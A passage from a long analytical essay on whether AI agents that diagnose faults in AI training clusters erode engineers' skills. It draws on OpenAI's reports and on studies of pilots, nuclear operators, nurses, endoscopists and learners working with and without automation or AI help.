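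The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models couldn't do the work. How weak depends on how many problems were faulty, and OpenAI writes only that "some" were. Suppose a model solved one problem out of 20, for a score of 5%. If eight of the 20 were impossible, the model solved one of the 12 fair ones, or 8%, which is still poor. If 18 were impossible, it solved one of the two fair ones, or 50%. The rise from very low scores to 78% is also a poor measure of how fast models improved, because the two tests used different problems.

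The impossible problems may have resembled real incidents in which the available evidence doesn't explain the fault. An engineer can then gather more evidence by adding a measurement, repeating the run with fuller logs or asking colleagues what they changed, while a model that has only a fixed set of files can't. Removing such problems makes a test fairer to the models, but it may also remove the part of the job that involves deciding what to find out next.

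Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff were using agents on real training runs. When the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, in February 2026, it said the team had used early versions to debug the model's own training. A product announcement is weak evidence too, since it favours successes. Still, researchers evidently found the agents useful despite the low scores.

### Fewer questions for the experts

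OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how its research organisation uses agents. Before June, agents worked fewer hours in total than people did. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Writing code was still a large part of their work, but their use for technical help and for monitoring runs had grown notably since January.

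OpenAI staff say that agents "excel at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure", though the company calls this anecdotal. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to improve its systems instead. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they did not take their questions to another channel run by people.

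A drop in work can't explain the fall in requests for help. Each researcher who ran experiments ran more of them in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, which should have produced more problems. Agents are the most likely explanation, but the infrastructure may also have become more reliable, or its documentation may have improved. Fewer requests also don't necessarily mean that researchers needed less help, because someone who accepts a wrong answer from an agent doesn't post a question.

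Researchers still had to steer the agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and how long each would have taken a person. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks judged to need four to eight hours of human work. This figure is hard to compare with Astra's 78% on bugs that took people hours to days, because most of those six months came before Astra's release and the tasks were of every kind, not just debugging. A bug in a test also has a definite answer, whereas a researcher may change their mind partway through a task about what they want. Some of the agents might also have eventually succeeded without the interventions.

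The classifier's figures leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable for most kinds of work, but for diagnosis it may remove some of the most interesting cases, in which the agent offered a cause, the symptom went away, and nobody found out whether the two were related.

### Freed or out of touch

Suppose an infrastructure team used to get 100 questions a week, ten of them hard, and now gets 30. If all ten hard ones are still among the 30, its experts have lost only easy questions and have gained time to fix whatever made people ask. The team that ended its sessions gave that kind of reason, and Palcuie hoped for the same at Anthropic. Researchers also benefit, because they can get an answer at any hour without admitting to a room of colleagues that they don't understand the scheduler.

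If only two of the hard questions are left, the experts are losing practice that they need. They also lose sight of the system as a whole. An expert who hears three people describe the same odd delay in one afternoon may suspect a shared cause that none of the three could have seen. If three agents each work around the delay for one researcher, nobody is in a position to make that connection. (Someone could have another agent search the records of these conversations for patterns, and perhaps OpenAI does.)

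Newcomers could lose more than the experts. At a help session they could watch someone rule out one cause after another, and in a shared channel they could read answers to questions they hadn't thought to ask. In a private exchange with an agent, they mostly just see their own problem get fixed. This extends Palcuie's learning problem to a whole research organisation. Newcomers can ask the agent to explain itself, and it will do so more patiently than a tired expert would, but it's unclear how many will ask when they have an experiment waiting.

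OpenAI could find out much of this from records it probably has. Its classifier already estimates how long a task would take a person, so the company could apply something similar to old and new posts in the support channel and count the hard ones. A steady number of hard questions would favour the view that agents have freed the experts. If the hard questions fell as fast as the easy ones, it would be worth checking whether experts now take longer over questions of equal difficulty. The company could also measure how many months newcomers take to start answering other people's questions.

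OpenAI could also use its debugging test to measure people's skill. The 41 bugs in the test took experienced researchers hours to days. OpenAI could give some of them to engineers who had never seen them, have the engineers work without an agent, and repeat this every year with new bugs of similar difficulty. If engineers who used to be quick got slower, that would directly support the claim about skill. It would be just as useful to test whether people who joined in 2026 find bugs as well after two years as people who joined in 2023 did at the same point.

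The interventions may be the best evidence for testing the fragility claim. OpenAI could take one model and one kind of infrastructure fault, and compare how often the agent succeeds when a veteran steers it and when a newcomer does. If veterans get much better results, the lab still depends on their skill and will lose something when it fades. If veterans and newcomers do equally well, the skill claim could be entirely true at OpenAI and do the company almost no harm.

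### How long people would need the skill

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that system can also run a cluster, the engineers who learned diagnosis before there were agents need to remember it for only about another year and a half, and most of them probably would. Their employer might never discover which new hires had not learned it.

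A company's target is not a forecast, and a novel incident is among the least well-defined tasks in engineering. But the argument doesn't depend on the schedule holding exactly. Never-skilling causes most of its harm after the veterans have left, which for many teams will take five or ten years. It would become the main problem only if agents stayed near Astra's level for a long time, and nothing in OpenAI's results suggests that they have stopped improving.

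Even with better agents, people would still have some reasons to understand these systems. OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision, and people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. They can't do that well if they have to take every diagnosis on trust. But checking a diagnosis is usually easier than finding one. An engineer who couldn't trace a fault alone might still be able to test a proposed fix competently, by applying it to half the machines and seeing which half recovers. So supervisors may need less skill than Bainbridge's operators did, at least for faults that allow such a test.

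A lab may also have to do without its best agent for a while. OpenAI now runs alignment tests that can block a new model from internal use, and it restricts Astra models for an initial period before staff can use them widely as coding agents. If OpenAI had to withdraw a model that was already diagnosing faults, it could presumably fall back on an older one. Engineers would then have to handle the incidents that the older model couldn't solve, which would be the ones they had practised least.

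OpenAI has shown that a lab can also stop, as Bainbridge's shutdown condition requires. On 20 July 2026 it temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewarded attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reworked their workflows, and until 6 August most of the compute used by Astra-class experiments went to testing the new safety and security measures.

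## Pilots, plant operators and nurses when automation fails

The AI companies' reports contain success rates for agents but very little on how well engineers would manage without them. Researchers in older fields have tested people directly by putting pilots, plant operators or nurses in a simulator or in front of a realistic case, arranging for something to go wrong, and recording what they do next. Some of these experiments are about lost skill. Others show people doing badly after a failure even though they had no skill to lose. This is a different problem, but it matters just as much for an AI lab.

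### Pilots without the flight computer

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in NASA's Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying time, 73% of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a route the pilots enter before departure. Each flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

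The researchers were following up a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

To test hand skills, Casner and colleagues switched off the automation in steps. The pilots first steered by hand while a display showed them which way to steer, then flew without the display. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying with everything off, yet the 16 together strayed off course only once in 48 assignments during the arrival. They had more trouble holding the right speed, and did worst when they combined manual and automatic control. During the missed approach, they missed 12 of 32 assigned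 speeds when they steered by hand with the automatic throttle on, but only two of 32 when they also worked the thrust levers themselves. Because similar errors occurred during the arrival, Casner and colleagues suspect that some pilots did not fully understand the automatic throttle when they used it without the autopilot.

The pilots did much worse on mental tasks. Without the flight management computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill all of them had learned but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 reached it. But four pilots failed to make a descent after reading the altitude aloud from the chart, seven misplaced the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot got through all three phases without such an error. The pilots evidently remembered how to work the equipment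 but lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

Each pilot also faced three instrument faults with the automatic warnings disabled. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Left the assigned path or came close to a stall | Found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
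| One heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings were false | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed the faults, but five did not compare the bad altimeter with the good ones, and all five left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, half of the pilots got between 4 and 13 stall warnings before they had the aircraft under control. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust.

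Cluster engineers face instrument faults as pilots do, though their work has no counterpart to the manual skills that the pilots had retained well. Like the pilots, an engineer who sees an odd reading has to think of comparing it with another source, decide which to believe, and act before the fault does more damage. Tencent's operations staff made the same mistake as the pilots with the bad altimeter when they trusted a single report of a network fault.

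The study cannot show that the pilots had got worse, because nobody had tested them earlier and there was no comparison group of pilots who navigate by beacon every week. Three of the 16 did not report considerable early training in handling puzzling instrument readings, so they may never have been good at this. The 1971 experiment tested the same people twice, but they had stopped flying completely between the tests. An airline pilot, like an engineer with an agent, still works with the system every day and might keep some skill by following what the automation does.

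Casner and colleagues looked for signs of this by asking the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds were on something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer navigated, and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false (0.76). Paying attention may have preserved pilots' skills, or some pilots may be both more distractible and less able. If attention does preserve skill, on-call engineers are in a worse position than pilots, because pilots are supposed to watch the automation, while the point of having an agent on call is to let the engineer sleep or do other work.

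### Does more automation make failures worse?

Other researchers have compared designs to see whether people cope worse with a failure when the automation had been doing more of the work. They call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main evidence for it, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them co-wrote in 2014. Automation can gather information, interpret it, choose an action or carry the action out. Its degree of automation (DOA) is higher if it reaches a later stage or has more authority within a stage.

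Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the designs by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is +1 if more automation always helped and −1 if it always hurt. An experiment with three designs has three pairs to compare, and if the more automated design did better in two pairs and worse in the third, the correlation is one third.

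While the automation worked, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.51, from 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, the average was −0.34, from nine. In five of those nine, more automation made people worse at taking over. Three found practically no relation, and one found a slight improvement. The effect is therefore moderately consistent, but the correlations show only its direction, not its size. A correlation of −1 could mean that people took two seconds longer to react or that they never recovered.

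The harm seemed greatest in experiments comparing designs that only supplied information with designs that chose the action. In these experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. On this evidence, an engineer would cope better with a breakdown after working with Tencent's checks, which narrow the search and leave people to confirm the cause, than after working with ByteRobust, which chooses and carries out a repair. But only two of these experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so I would not design a cluster around this correlation.

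In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students who learned the task for the experiment, so they had no years of practice to lose. When they struggled after a breakdown, they had probably lost track of what the system was doing. The meta-analysis also found weaker evidence of this, a correlation of −0.29 between the degree of automation and people's awareness of the situation. These results support Bainbridge's point about the operator's mental picture but don't test her claim about lost skill. Even an engineer who is excellent at diagnosis could start badly if an agent has already spent 20 minutes changing things. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, an August 2026 report on a discussion among incident specialists, lists this among the risks of bringing people in late.

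### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief equipment by hand and with a computerised procedure system at three degrees of automation. At some point a valve would fail to close. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find that more automation made the crews worse at dealing with the valve, and the crews' measured awareness of the situation rose with automation.

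Jamieson and Skraaning had already reached similar conclusions in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), which re-examined a 2009 experiment. In the experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed, which is quite close to an on-call engineer's job. Experts searched the results for cases in which operators had lost track of what the plant was doing and marked 17 of 144 as probable. The researchers did not find the expected drop in performance in those 17. However, the operators were new to automation that ran the whole plant, so there had not been time for their skills to decline from relying on it.

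Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect. The valve failed, but the procedure system kept working and might well have helped people handle the failure. To test the effect, the researchers would have had to make the procedure system stop working or suggest a wrong step. Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews per condition, the experiment may have been too small to reveal a difference, and it did not measure routine performance. The operators did report more trouble staying involved as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.

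Skraaning and Jamieson later argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow as well as too broad. They reviewed three aviation safety events that narrow definitions do not cover. In a real accident, automation may work exactly as its designers intended but act on false data from a sensor.

Both kinds of failure occur in a cluster. If a GPU breaks and an agent correctly identifies it, the agent is like the procedure system and the GPU is like the valve. The nuclear experiment gives some reason to think that engineers will handle such faults at least as well with the agent as without it. If the agent gives up or identifies the wrong machine, the aid itself has failed, and the experiment does not cover this, as Wickens and colleagues point out.

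So the lumberjack effect remains a laboratory result, mostly from studies of students, that nobody has clearly confirmed or ruled out among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning also distrust predictions from simple laboratory tasks because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. If they are right, their own results from nuclear plants may be an equally uncertain guide to training clusters.

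### Nurses and a wrong prediction

InfoQ also reports that correct AI diagnoses help people substantially, while misleading ones can leave them worse off than having no AI. It attributes this to research discussed by J. Paul Reed but does not name the study. The description closely fits an experiment in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), which tested whether AI helped nurses recognise patients who were about to need emergency care.

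Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten patients from a display of vital signs, laboratory results and personal details, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Sometimes they had no AI help. Otherwise they also saw the AI's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care soon, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

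More accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%. A fall that large makes sense if the score is the gap between nurses' concern for patients in danger and their concern for the others. For example, a nurse without AI might rate her concern at 7 for patients in danger and 4 for the others, a gap of three points. If a wrong prediction changes these ratings to 4 and 5, the gap becomes minus one, a fall of 133%, and the nurse is more worried about the patients who are safe.

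The AI's notes hardly helped. People followed the prediction, which the display showed as a solid red bar, even when the notes did not support it. This is discouraging for arrangements like NVIDIA's, in which an agent recommends a fix and an engineer reviews the evidence before acting, because the nurses and students also had the evidence in front of them. Unlike them, however, an engineer can run another query or test the suspect machine.

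The participants did badly because they believed the AI. Lost skill cannot explain these results, because they had not spent years relying on it. Whether experienced people are harder to mislead matters for the fragility claim, because if they are, a lab whose engineers lose experience will act on more wrong diagnoses. The researchers accounted for clinical experience in their analysis, but only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses, so the experiment could hardly settle the question. Experience did protect someone in the case of Palcuie's lost cache.

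The figures also give a rough estimate of how often an agent has to be right to help on average. If both percentages are relative to the same score without AI, a gain of 55% and a loss of 100% cancel out when the advice is right about two times in three. GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of the bugs in OpenAI's debugging test, so an agent that good would leave people better off on average, even if all its failures misled them. But this average counts every incident equally. If the agent is wrong mostly about novel incidents, and these stop a run for days instead of minutes, the lab could still lose more training time than it gains.

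Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. A lab could do this with past incidents by giving engineers a correct agent report for some and a wrong one for others, then counting how many wrong reports the engineers reject.

### How a training cluster differs

Time pressure probably explains some of the pilots' errors, especially when stall warnings were going off. An engineer whose run has stopped has time to catch up on what the agent did, which should also reduce the harm found in the laboratory experiments. But checking another altimeter takes only a moment, and five of the 16 pilots did not do it. Extra time would not help an engineer who does not think to check a second source.

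Pilots and nuclear operators also have to practise. Casner and colleagues explain that pilots are allowed to fly by visual rules without passengers after almost two years without flying, but that the limit is six months for flying by instruments, which relies more on mental skills. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the US nuclear regulator began requiring plants to have simulators for operators' licensing tests and regular retraining, according to *Novices as models of expert operators*. Engineers don't need a licence to go on call for a training cluster, so Jamieson and Skraaning's licensed crews may have coped better than these engineers would after the same amount of time with automation.

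Meta's engineers on Llama 3 met the pilots' six-month standard for staying in practice, since each would have handled a hard case roughly every five months, assuming a rota of eight. If an agent as good as Astra took over most of the numerical errors, each engineer would wait about a year between hard cases, twice the limit. The comparison is loose because engineers do related work between incidents, while a grounded pilot does not fly at all.

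Required practice doesn't always work. Seven of the pilots in Casner's study said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the three faults no better than the other pilots did. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

Equipment changes much faster in a cluster than in a cockpit. Radio beacons still work as they did when the pilots learned to use them, so that skill would still have been useful if they had kept it. A cluster's next servers may fail in new ways, as Meta's did. Some of what an engineer knows about particular faults will go out of date whether or not an agent takes over the work, so losing it matters less to the lab. A general method, such as checking a reading against a second source, stays useful for longer.

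The automation also changes, sometimes in ways that the people who depend on it don't know about. Hollnagel and Dekker describe how Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training to fly the 737 MAX. The new aircraft had software that could push its nose down, which neither pilots nor airlines knew existed. Two of the aircraft crashed. On-call engineers usually know when they get a new agent, but not where it will go wrong, and what they learned about the old agent's mistakes may no longer apply.

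The biggest difference is still that engineers can stop a run and go back to a checkpoint, whereas a nurse can't restore a patient to last night's condition, so trying wrong advice does much less harm in a training run. If an agent blames a machine for a crash, the engineer can remove it, restart, and often find out within hours whether the crashes stop. Checking a diagnosis takes longer when the error is silent. Suppose an agent had told Hugging Face's engineers that noisy data was holding SmolLM3 back. They could have reshuffled the data, restarted the run and watched the loss fall as usual, and it might have taken them another two days to learn from the test scores that the agent was wrong.

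## Doctors and programmers after AI help is removed

Casner's study could not show whether the pilots had got worse. Researchers have since compared doctors' work before and after AI was introduced, which provides evidence about deskilling. Others have given AI help to a randomly chosen half of a group of learners, which provides evidence about never-skilling. In both kinds of study, people then had to work without the AI, as an engineer does when an agent fails to complete a task.

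### Colonoscopies on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this share at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial, so the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

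The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, when the doctors were still getting used to the software. Before the introduction, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

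Differences between the two groups are a bigger concern than chance. The days with AI were chosen at random, but all the examinations in the first group took place in the autumn and most of those in the second took place in the winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, longer trends and changes in the mix of cases as other possible explanations. The study did not include similar centres that never received AI, which would have shown whether detection fell there too.

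*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gathers the objections that other doctors have published. One is that the patients in the two periods differed. Those in the second period were three years younger at the median, and younger people have far fewer adenomas. But a larger share were men (45% against 38%), and men have more adenomas. The odds of finding an adenoma were 27% lower in the second period before any adjustment and 31% lower after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, which weakens the objection as far as those two factors are concerned. The patients' reasons for having the examination could also matter, and the records give none for more than a third of them.

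The study also covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Without those times, we can't tell whether the doctors noticed less or spent less time looking.

Critics also point out that the secondary measures did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This 20% drop is almost the same as the 21% drop in the main measure, but the average is noisier because a few patients have many adenomas. The critics have a better argument with advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, because the average stayed at about 0.06 per examination. But advanced adenomas are rare, and the margin of error was about half the average, so the study could have missed a moderate fall.

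Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, which they think "points to a genuine change in behavior". The doctors' behaviour may have changed rather than their skill. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the period the researchers analysed, they used AI in 734 examinations, or about 39 each, and still did nearly half of their examinations without it. It seems unlikely that they lost the ability to recognise an adenoma, because Bainbridge's account of skills fading through lack of use applies to people who get less practice than this.

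A lapse of effort or attention fits better. The researchers suggest that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, according to Scientific American. If something similar happens to engineers, practice may not be what they need most. Knowing that the agent is off may not be enough to restore their attention either, since the Polish doctors knew the AI was off from the missing marks on their screens.

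### A second trial, in Norway

The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Mori had also worked on the Polish study, and told Scientific American that its finding needed confirming.

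The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, that share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, and none of these differences was significant.

This makes a large loss of skill less likely, but the two results are closer than they look. In Norway the odds of finding a polyp fell by 7%, with a margin of error from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. In Poland the margin of error ran from an 11% fall to a 47% fall. A true fall of 15% or 20% would fit both. The Norwegian count also leaves out the smallest polyps, which an inattentive doctor would presumably miss first. The AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

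The other seven doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. AI raised their share from 31.9% to 39.5%. After they lost the AI, the share was 36.3%, but their patients were older by then. After adjustment for such differences, the odds were almost the same as at the start, so the 36.3% may not mean that the doctors had learned something.

That result is slightly uncomfortable for people who were still learning the job. An average of about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, and one might have expected them to improve in that time with or without the AI. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase (three did 25 or fewer), and no comparison group learned without AI, so the trial can't show whether the AI held them back.

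### Programmers learning a new library

The randomised trial that Anthropic ran on whether AI help stops programmers from learning, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), did have such a comparison group. The researchers asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half of the programmers could consult a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full answer on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

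According to Anthropic's summary, the programmers who had AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to about 27 percentage points.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code, and smallest on questions that asked what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score. Their explanation is that people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. Palcuie thinks incident responders become skilled in much the same way.

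The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not significant. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The AI was still of some use, since everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. In a smaller pilot, where people were also struggling with Python's basic syntax, the AI group was significantly faster. An agent that saves an on-call engineer several hours offers a better trade-off than this assistant did.

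Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had AI by how they used it. Twelve relied on it to do the work. Some handed over everything, some started with questions and then handed over the rest, and some had it repeatedly find and fix their errors. These groups' average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. Another 12 asked for explanations with the code or after it, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. Their groups averaged from 65% to 86%. Weighted by group size, the average was about 33% for those who relied on the AI and 69% for those who asked for explanations. The 69% is roughly the same as the average for people who had no AI.

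Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned only access to the AI, and participants chose how to use it, so this result does not prove that asking for explanations protects learning. Someone who already half understands a subject finds it easier to ask about its concepts, and would probably have done well on the quiz without an assistant. The programmers without AI must also have had a stronger half and a weaker half, but there were no chat records to sort them by. To learn whether the way of asking makes a difference, researchers would have to assign it at random too. Each group of AI users was also tiny, with between two and seven people.

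The four people who kept asking the AI to debug their code most resembled an engineer working through an incident with an agent. They scored lowest, at 24%, and took the longest, at 31 minutes. Their method may have been bad for learning, or they may have been people who would have got stuck anyway.

More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and the people without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Never-skilling is therefore a danger to experienced engineers as well as new hires. When the equipment changes, as it did at Meta, an engineer who knows the old cluster well could still never learn how the new one fails.

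### Experiments that disagree

Other short experiments from 2026 had mixed results. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three of these experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions. The group then lost access to the AI without warning for the last three problems. They solved 57% of those three and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

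That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that people with AI could pass by copying. Together with an attention check, this removed 26% of the people who worked alone but only 3% of the AI group, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%.

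Adults do not forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the AI group had either missed the warm-up that the others got from the earlier problems or become less willing to work at a hard one. Liu and colleagues emphasise the second explanation and suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow. If so, the AI group's effort fell more than its ability, as may also have happened in Poland. The drop in effort might be smaller among engineers, because Liu's participants could skip a problem without penalty and an engineer with a stopped run cannot.

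*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In supervised sessions, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Some sessions allowed AI and others forbade it. All the students took a test without AI immediately afterwards. Those who had been allowed to use AI for the essay scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

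The students with AI spent no longer on the assignment. They spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and they enjoyed the assignment more. In an October revision, Contractor and Reyes report that the gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. The students chose how to use AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between the programmers.

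Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) also found that people who practised writing with an AI tool improved more on a test a day later than people who practised without one, even though they put in less effort. A further experiment suggested that people may learn from the AI's examples. These results count against the view that people learn only by struggling, and they suggest that an engineer could learn something from reading an agent's diagnosis. But a reader can see most of what makes a letter good in the letter itself, whereas a diagnosis may leave out the explanations that the agent tried and rejected.

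*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, August 2026) reports another experiment, on how long people think before they ask for help. In it, 124 people solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order from a set of clues. For 20 minutes in the middle, two thirds of them could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object. Each press took away a fraction of the point they earned for solving a puzzle, and the researchers varied that fraction at random.

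All three groups improved with practice. By the final phase, when nobody had help, people who had never had the button were placing 1.95 more correct objects per minute than at the start. The increase was 1.66 for those who had paid a high price for help and 1.32 for those who had paid a low one. This order is consistent with cheap help displacing learning, but the evidence is weak, since even the difference between no help and cheap help could easily be due to chance. People who had cheap help were as accurate at the end as the others, but slower.

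Wu and colleagues then looked at how long each person worked on a puzzle before first asking for help. Each extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. The number of requests made no difference once they adjusted for people's initial ability. So if two people asked for help equally often, the one who thought first would tend to learn more. Wu and colleagues point out that this is also an association, because nobody made people wait before asking.

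| Experiment | What people did with AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote code with a new library | 15 to 17 points lower, minutes later |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solved fraction problems | 6 points lower, minutes later |
| Contractor and Reyes | Studied a topic and wrote an essay | 6.7 points higher at once, 5.1 after a week |
| Lira and colleagues | Practised writing | Greater improvement after a day |
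| Wu and colleagues | Solved logic puzzles | Slower improvement when help was cheap, on weak evidence |

### Which part of the work the AI takes

Most of these results are consistent if the effect of AI help depends on whether the AI takes over the work that the later test measures. Liu's participants could have the AI solve fraction problems, and were then tested on more fraction problems. Shen and Tamkin's participants could have the AI fix their errors, and they did worst on questions about errors. Contractor and Reyes tested what students knew about a topic, but the AI mainly reduced the time students spent writing, which left them more time to read. The writing experiment fits less well, unless people studied what the AI wrote.

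Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, offers a similar explanation but warns that nobody has established it. Researchers can assign the kind of help a system gives, but not how a person uses it. Someone can copy a hint without thinking, or check a complete answer line by line. The best support comes from an experiment that assigned high-school students different kinds of help. Those who practised with ordinary GPT-4 later did worse in an exam, while those whose version gave hints showed no detectable loss.

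On this account, an agent that identifies the faulty machine and the cause of the fault harms the engineer's skill, because working out the cause is the skill in question. An agent that collects logs, lines up their timestamps and draws the graphs could help, since it takes over the clerical work and leaves more time for interpretation. Tencent's checks, which leave the engineer to confirm the cause, are somewhere in between. But the agent that diagnoses the fault also gets the run restarted soonest, so a lab would not want to give it up during an incident just to teach someone.

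### Months and years instead of minutes

These experiments gave people AI for less than an hour and tested them within a week or so. An on-call engineer may work with an agent for years and is responsible for a system they already know. The effects could add up, or people could get used to the agent and learn to compensate. Liu and colleagues leave this question open. Fan argues that companies' usage data cannot settle it, because the data record what people produce with AI and not what they can do without it.

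A few studies cover longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The data did not show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT appeared, users with more of these signs improved their ratings slightly less than others did, and the difference was about 6% of the average gain.

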